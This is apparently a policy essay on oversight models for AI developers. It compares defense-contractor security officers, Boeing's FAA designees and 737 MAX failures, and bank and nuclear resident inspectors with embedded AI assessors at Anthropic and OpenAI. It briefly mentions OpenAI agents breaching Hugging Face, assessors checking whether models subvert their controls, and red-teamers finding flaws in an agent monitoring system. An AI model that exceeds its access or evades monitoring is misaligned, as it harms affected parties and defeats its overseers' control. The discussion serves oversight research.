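At least once a year, the company must inspect its own security program and write a formal report, which it keeps for government reviewers. According to eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the senior management official then certifies four things to the security agency in writing:

1. The company has carried out the self-inspection.
2. The other key managers have heard the results.
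3. The company has taken appropriate corrective action.
4. Management fully supports the security program.

The certificate has no knowledge qualifier, but it also does not cover whether the company obeyed the rules or kept its secrets. It can be true even if someone broke the rules, as can a certificate that covers only an AI developer's log of training runs. A prosecutor could much more easily prove that nobody carried out an inspection than that management gave less than full support.

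Government reviewers can arrive unannounced and examine any area under the company's control. The company must also let them interview employees in private during working hours. Employees can report problems to a government hotline instead of the security officer, which is useful if they think the officer will side with management.

### Directors who answer to the government

If a company has a foreign owner, the people with power over the security officer may want the secrets themselves. The rule therefore adds board-level safeguards that depend on how much control the owner has.

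| Foreign owner's position | Arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot place anyone on the board | Board resolution | The board certifies that the owner will have no access to secrets, and confirms every year that the resolution still works |
| Can place someone on the board but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one outside director joins the board |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | Outside directors join the board, and the owner cannot have a majority |
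| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | US citizens approved by the government vote the owner's shares |

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British weapons maker, operates under a special security agreement.

Outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens with clearances who live in the United States and had no ties to the company or its owner before first joining. Proxy holders manage the company independently, although the owner may keep a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger. Outside directors have less power. The security agency's *Comparison* of the two arrangements states that under a special security agreement the owner keeps its ownership rights and the outside directors monitor its decisions.

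Corporate directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a different role for these directors in a 1996 report. They are to represent the Defense Department's interests by guarding against unauthorized access to secrets and company actions that could harm classified work.

Together with executives on the board who have clearances, they form a government security committee. It must ensure that the company promptly investigates violations and reports those it confirms. Its chair sends the security agency an annual report on any acts of noncompliance, intentional or not. This report reveals more than the ordinary self-inspection certificate.

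The committee also makes the security officer more independent. At an ordinary contractor, the senior management official appoints the officer, and the rule does not require the government's consent to a dismissal. The company only has to report the change. At a foreign-owned contractor under one of the three stronger arrangements, the committee's chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the officer.

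The outside directors are themselves hard to dismiss. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) lists removing "problematic" outside directors as a challenge of these arrangements. Brower and Capito write that such directors may complain to the government about improper control. They are lawyers writing for companies, which see the difficulty of removing directors as a problem, but for the government it is a safeguard.

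A security officer has the advantage of being in the building every day, whereas an outside director who attends a few meetings a year relies on others to notice a missing file. The rule combines the two roles by making the officer the committee's principal adviser.

A company can dismiss its facility security officer, but the officer still has some reason to resist pressure because the government controls the officer's clearance. An officer who hides a breach to keep their job risks losing the clearance that similar jobs require.

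### What auditors and investigators found

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that the agency conducted over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, a facility would get a visit about once every three years. The agency carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections, according to HSToday. The agency had over 470 people and spent more than $160 million on this work, according to GAO's summary. GAO had already found in 2018 that the agency failed to review about 60 percent of facilities in fiscal year 2016.

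The agency documented 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, about one for every 15 facilities. ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system, and 11.5 percent involved improper storage. Most of these were probably accidents, which are the easiest violations to report because they leave traces on computers and rarely end a career. The total does not show how many deliberate violations went unreported.

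Some companies have reported late or not at all. In 2005, GAO found that contractors had waited months before telling the Defense Security Service about certain foreign business deals.

A more serious failure came before the September 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, in which Aaron Alexis killed 12 people. Alexis was a computer technician with a Secret clearance who worked for a subcontractor called The Experts. In August, about six weeks before the shooting, he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body with a microwave machine. The Experts withdrew his access to classified information but restored it two days later. The company did not report the episode to the government because its managers decided the information was only rumor and innuendo.

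The industrial security rule forbids reports based on "rumor or innuendo". That protects employees from malicious gossip, but it also gives a company an excuse not to file awkward reports. A duty to report suspicious training runs would work better if it listed specific triggers, such as a large job that nobody can explain.

The security agency can punish a company in two main ways. If it invalidates the facility clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts but can continue existing ones if the government customer agrees. If it revokes the clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The agency can also act against individuals, because a company can keep its clearance only if the people in all three posts keep theirs.

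Other penalties come from outside the clearance system. Hewlett-Packard, which had hired The Experts, ended the contract after the shooting. In 2015 the software company NetCracker and its customer, Computer Sciences Corporation, paid a total of $12.75 million to settle allegations that they had used workers without clearances on a Defense Department contract. A former NetCracker employee had sued on the government's behalf and received about $2.4 million of the settlement, much more than anything a security officer can receive for reporting under the industrial security rule.

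It is less clear that the government would revoke the clearance of a contractor it relies on. Booz Allen Hamilton continued to work for US intelligence agencies after two of its employees, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, turned out to have taken large numbers of secret files. But the company does not appear to have hidden either theft, so these cases are weak evidence of how the government would treat a large contractor that covered up a theft.

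### From secrets to training runs

At least one frontier developer already has a facility clearance. DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has advertised for a security officer who would oversee self-inspections and the reporting of violations.

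OpenAI may also have a facility clearance. It has agreed to deploy its models in classified environments, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and it has advertised for someone with expert knowledge of the industrial security rule. Neither fact proves that the company itself has a clearance. The rule forbids companies to use their clearances for advertising, which may be why there is little public information about them.

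The industrial security rule protects classified information and does not limit AI development. A security officer at Anthropic would have to report the theft of a classified file, but not an oversized training run on an ordinary cluster. Congress could add such runs to the list of reportable events without creating a new post.

A compliance officer at an AI developer would probably be less effective than a security officer at a defense contractor. A contractor usually gains nothing when an employee leaks a customer's secrets, so its managers and its security officer both want to prevent leaks. But a developer that breaks a cap on training gets a more capable model, and the executives who ordered the run could dismiss the officer. The arrangements for foreign-owned contractors are a better model because they are designed for cases where the people in control may be the threat. A developer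 could have outside directors, approved by the authorities, whose consent it would need to replace its compliance officer.

The authorities would also need a way to punish the developer. The security agency belongs to the Defense Department, which is often the contractor's customer, so a contractor that loses its clearance also loses the business that depends on it. That threat gives a company good reason to report a small breach promptly, but it may also tempt the company to hide a breach serious enough to make it lose its clearance.

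The department's dispute with Anthropic shows how much a customer can do to a contractor while leaving its facility clearance in place. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense contracts. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that the department also canceled an arrangement worth up to $200 million. The company still had its clearance when it sued in March, according to the complaint reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

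Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The appeal concerned a separate designation under another law. Whichever view prevails, a developer with large government contracts has a lot to lose by angering the government.

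A foreign verifier has no such leverage over the developer. China, for example, could not withdraw an American clearance, and it has no defense contracts with the developer to cancel. It could threaten to leave the agreement, but that would punish the whole country for one company's violation. To put similar pressure on the developer, the United States could require a license to operate large clusters, make truthful reporting a condition of the license, and agree to investigate when the verifier finds a discrepancy.

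The current rules would also hinder verification. A contractor must report any effort to elicit information from an employee with a clearance, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting one. If a Chinese inspector asked such an employee about a training run, the security officer would probably have to report the inspector. An agreement would need an exemption for authorized inspections, and security officers would still have to watch for spies posing as inspectors.

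## Boeing employees who act for the aviation regulator

About 1,000 Boeing employees make decisions on behalf of the company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas facility security officers report to the government but make no decisions for it. The Boeing employees, known as designees, check parts of the company's designs and aircraft. When a designee finds that a part meets the safety rules, the finding counts as the FAA's. Boeing pays the designees and supervises their work.

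The FAA has delegated some of its work to people in the industry for more than 50 years. It set up the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005.

### How delegation works

The approval of a new aircraft system goes roughly like this:

1. Boeing lists the rules that apply to the system and proposes how to show that it meets each one.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to leave to designees.
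3. Boeing's engineers test the system and write up the evidence.
4. A designee reviews the evidence and, if satisfied, finds on the FAA's behalf that the system complies.
5. The FAA reviews some of the designees' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and certifies the aircraft.

The FAA meant to leave routine checks to designees and keep new or safety-critical features for itself, but it did not follow this division with the 737 MAX, an airliner it certified in March 2017. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated tasks included work on new flight-control software that the FAA had at first kept for itself.

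### What the designees knew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by automatically pushing the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

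The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and found that designees had known about several of the problems:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about the test.
- In 2013, a designee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
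- In 2015, a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In 2016, a designee asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor changes but found "No real requirement violation".
- In 2017, a designee knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work.

The committee found no evidence that any designee told the FAA about these matters. Much of this silence was legal, because no rule specifically required designees to report their concerns. Their job was to decide whether a design met the requirements, and a design can do that and still be dangerous. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification followed the rules. If they are right, an executive could have truthfully certified the plane's compliance before either crash.

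An AI developer's designee who checked only the log of training runs could end up in the same position. A duty to report anything that might change the authority's decision would also cover a suspicion that a run was over the cap.

It is less certain that the FAA would have acted on a warning. It first got a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, and had not finished its internal review when the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed that March. The committee also describes FAA managers who overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787.

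### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. He dealt with the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need. He represented Boeing, unlike a designee, who is supposed to represent the FAA.

In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

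Prosecutors said Forkner discovered the change in November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. According to the October 2021 indictment, he then hid what he had learned so that the FAA would not require more expensive training. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign, and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two of the six counts. In March 2022, a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four, all for wire fraud.

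Jurors needed only a reasonable doubt to acquit Forkner, so the verdict does not prove that he was a scapegoat. But the case shows how hard it is to convict one employee when knowledge is spread across a company. A fraud conviction requires one person who both knew the truth and set out to deceive. The managers knew about the redesign, some designees knew about the simulator test, and Forkner was the one talking to the FAA about training. On the defense's account, Forkner did not know enough, and the people who knew more were not the ones who misled the FAA's training officials.

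Boeing had settled in January 2021, accepting responsibility for deceiving the FAA and agreeing to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. The settlement blamed two technical pilots and cleared senior management of facilitating the misconduct. This could reasonably worry compliance officers who fear becoming scapegoats. An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring the executive who approves a training run to sign the company's statements to the authority about it. An engineer in Forkner's position would then not be the only person answerable for a false statement.

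### Pressure and reporting lines

Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed its own designees, and its managers and advisers filtered what the designees sent to the FAA. The filtering spared the agency's specialists frequent questions, but an international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX found that it also kept designees from raising concerns freely.

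One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared. The FAA could be slow to enforce it, and in one case took more than three years to remove a designee whose work concerned it. But designees may have behaved differently simply because they believed the FAA, rather than Boeing, controlled their careers.

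Surveys give some idea of how much pressure designees felt:

| Date and organizer | Who took part | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, Boeing | More than 520 designees | 39% | 29% |
| 2019, Boeing | About 60% of 1,000 designees | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| May to July 2021, FAA | Apparently 32 of about 1,400 designees | 35% | No figure published |
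| May 2022, Integrity Lab for Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 designees | 14% | 24% |

The committee obtained the 2016 results from a whistleblower. Of the designees who reported pressure, 80 percent had felt it more than once. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he emphasized that 97 percent of employees understood how to report pressure. That figure is not very reassuring if more than a quarter feared the consequences of reporting it.

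For 2019, Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives the lower figure, which is for "interference". AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives the higher one, which is for "undue pressure". The FAA's sample is too small to establish a trend. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports a sample of 32, so 35 percent would be about 11 people.

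The 2022 survey had new questions and an outside organizer, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the drop to 14 percent is probably too large for those changes alone to explain. Fear of retaliation fell more slowly. By 2022, more designees feared it than reported any interference, so Boeing could not assume it would hear about every case. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, said about 20 percent of employees at large multinational companies typically report such fear. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the result terrible. Dostert has the better argument, because these employees act for a regulator, and an ordinary corporate level of fear is too high for that job.

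The pressure was often subtle, and some designees told the FAA in 2021 that it came from engineers trying to stay on schedule. One had to explain a refusal to a manager and indicated that the company then looked for another designee who would approve it, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. An arms exporter with several empowered officials can get around one official's refusal in the same way.

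### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with a designee's work. The supervisor can face a civil fine for each violation, and designees must promptly report interference. This makes the person who applies the pressure personally liable, whereas most of the laws discussed so far hold the person who signs liable.

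The ban is narrower than it sounds, because the U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or as other duties that conflict with the designee's work for the FAA. It probably covers a manager who shouts at a designee, but it may not cover one who politely asks every morning when the approval will be ready, or one who takes the paperwork to somebody else.

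Since January 2022, the Act has also required the FAA to approve each new designee that a manufacturer selects. The FAA had complained in 2021 that Boeing was appointing younger employees without enough technical expertise. The agency must also assign its own experts to advise designees at the largest manufacturers, and Boeing says that each of its designees now has a named contact at the FAA. This restores part of the system that existed before 2005.

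An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024. The Air Current reports that the panel found Boeing's reorganization of how its designees were managed had "decreased opportunities for interference". But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* adds that designees still feared retaliation, which the panel thought affected how well they did their work for the FAA. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

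Later evidence is also mixed. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the designee had found that the plane did not meet standards. The designee's finding suggests that some designees resist pressure. But the alleged pressure came more than two years after Congress banned interference, and the entire proposed fine is far less than the price of one 737 MAX.

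### Why the FAA still delegates

In a letter released by her office, Senator Maria Cantwell called for the FAA to oversee designees directly again, as it had before 2005 (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2020). Few people propose abolishing designees, because the FAA does not have enough staff to review new Boeing designs by itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021). When the international panel studied the MAX, the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 designees. Even if the agency could afford to hire hundreds more, many of the people who best understand a new flight-control system work on it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

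The safety record also counts in favor of delegation. According to the FAA, deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent over two decades in which manufacturers did much of the certification work. Although other improvements contributed to that decline, and the FAA published the figures in August 2018, two months before the first MAX crash, the record suggests that delegation doesn't always fail.

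Delegation works only if the regulator can check what its designees do, and the FAA was weak at this. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's system did not make designees independent enough and that FAA engineers struggled to combine certifying aircraft with overseeing designees. The office's later audit of Boeing's factories, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), judged the FAA's oversight ineffective.

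A new authority for AI would probably depend on company employees even more than the FAA does, since developers employ many of the people who understand the largest training runs. Assessors employed by an outside body would be less exposed to pressure over pay, but they would need time to learn a developer's systems. If the authority uses designees, it could let them count the operations in routine runs and have its own staff handle runs that are close to the cap or have an unclear purpose. It would also need enough engineers of its own to recount some routine runs, and a say in the designees' pay and promotion.

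## Outside assessors working inside AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices and use some of their internal systems. These embedded assessors have another employer, so unlike Boeing's designees, they do not depend on the company they assess for pay or promotion.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Its main example is a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it. Testing before release can also miss violations of a cap on training, because a developer can exceed the cap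 with a model it never releases.

### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work.

METR's team at Anthropic has six people. They get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was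 justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR signed off on it. Anthropic could also veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

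METR published its first high-access assessment on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

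The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, it put the central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to dispute either point.

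However, readers cannot check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate worry that some information could help other developers move faster. But for this assessment it could redact anything not already public, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. This was perhaps because the work had begun in August, before that announcement.

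Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. For an agreement that caps training, the most important check is on how a developer uses its chips, and here the developer could cancel it.

### Whether METR can afford to be critical

Responding to Amodei's proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

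METR does at least have its own funding. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of the company's models. METR says it does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers, and its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It has also criticized Anthropic before, finding in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence (METR, 2026).

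This record makes it hard to argue that METR is too friendly to criticize Anthropic, but Gyges is right that METR has little power. It can replace a donor more easily than access to a frontier developer, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Job offers are another temptation. One team member declined an offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

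### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later, the company announced narrower agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether its models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
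- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

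Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting than oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce mentions no duty to tell a government about anything it finds.

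Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would be a serious weakness under a training cap, because a developer that had exceeded the cap would have a strong reason to keep the model internal.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a form of attestation. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. But the attestation comes from the company, and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes do not require a named person to take responsibility for it.

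NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce starts work in early December, so its report on the pilot cannot appear before the new year. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

In a shorter exercise earlier in 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

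### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the one at the largest American banks, where regulators station examiners year-round. Like the examiners, the assessors have desks on site and daily contact with the company, but they lack the examiners' legal powers. Federal law lets a national bank examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs the examination faces up to five years in prison. The regulator can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice, and remove its executives.

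The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its regulations require the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The operator is thus legally required to provide the kind of "employee-like access" that Anthropic grants by choice, and can lose its license if it refuses.

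An outside assessor at an AI developer has none of these powers of a bank examiner. An engineer who lies to METR probably commits no crime, because METR is not a public authority. If a developer withholds a log, the assessor can only ask again and then publish the refusal. Redactions therefore do more damage at an AI developer than at a bank, where the regulator sees what examiners find and can act on it, even though most findings are never made public.

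Even with these powers, resident inspectors miss problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had roughly 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of routine reports and that the examiners had not pursued the missing data.

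Another danger is capture, in which inspectors come to share the interests or outlook of the company they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and hesitated to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

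The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had similar trouble. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak without recognizing their importance. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. This suggests that the pressure can affect managers at headquarters as well as inspectors who work alongside plant staff.

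Regulators try to prevent capture by rotating staff and restricting where they can work afterward. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site, and the lead examiner at a large national bank rotates after about five. Former senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

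It is hard to measure how much rotation helps. The best evidence on whether it matters who inspects comes from state-chartered banks in the United States, which federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that banks with more lenient state supervisors failed more often. The leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from fewer resources. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Adding a second inspector from a different body may therefore help more than rotating in a new one from the same body.

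Rotation also means losing the years of knowledge a departing inspector has built up. A six-week pilot carries little risk of capture, but the assessor may leave just as they start to understand the company's systems.

### Verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would give some outside assessors a legal right of access. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Only the largest developers would need one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the threshold at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years.

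The organization could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting up to 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding.

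| Who inspects | Source of access | Who gets the findings | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessors in 2026 | Agreement with the developer | The public, after redactions | The assessor can publish the refusal |
| Bank examiners | Federal law | The regulator, in confidence | Orders, fines or prosecution |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Federal regulations | The regulator, which publishes most reports | Orders, fines or loss of the license |
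| FRONTIER Act organizations | The bill, if it passes | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

The duty to refer is the closest any of these AI arrangements comes to an embedded compliance officer's duty to report, but it applies only to emergencies. An organization that discovered a training run slightly over a cap would not have to refer it unless the model also posed an imminent danger. The developer would also choose its own verification organization, a situation similar to that of accounting firms before 2002. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this problem, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether these organizations remain independent of the industry.

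It is also unclear what outside assessors would measure. Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Two competent organizations could look at the same records and disagree about whether a risk was imminent, though they would be unlikely to disagree about whether a run had exceeded a numerical cap.

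### Auditors from a treaty body

Treaty proposals would bring in assessors from abroad. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow an international body to place auditors in organizations at high risk of doing forbidden research. Scher's later proposal would use full-time auditors who report to a body that includes the developer's foreign rivals. Neither the developer nor its government would pay the auditors' salaries directly.

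The main objection is that secrets could leak. An auditor who spends months inside a frontier developer will learn which methods work and which have failed. If that knowledge reached a rival state, the agreement could speed up the race it was meant to slow. Anthropic already worries about this with an American nonprofit that makes its work public in English, and it would presumably worry more about a Chinese inspector.

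Outside bodies are also targets for hackers. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later tried and failed to reach its internal data through an exposed part of its network. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses. An international body that held the secrets of every frontier developer would attract much more capable attackers.

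Supporters reply that an auditor can work on site, on the developer's own devices, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI, so that files never leave the building. They say the auditing body can also limit what its own staff know. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff discuss the most sensitive projects only by codename (METR 2026). Supporters add that auditors of a training cap need much less information than METR did, because they have to establish how large the training runs were but not why the models improved.

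The last reply is the most promising, but it does not fully answer the objection. Anthropic names computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and that includes the size of a run. The auditors could see the figure and report only whether it was below the cap. The developer's rivals would then learn very little, though they would have to trust the auditors.

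Arms control offers a precedent for keeping inspectors close without letting them see everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's site. They checked whether anything leaving through the gate was large enough to be a banned missile, but had no general right to tour the factory. Inspectors could not check what leaves a data center this way, because a finished model can be sent out through a cable. They could instead measure the electricity coming in, but this reveals little about what the chips are doing.

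### Outsiders and employees with a duty to report

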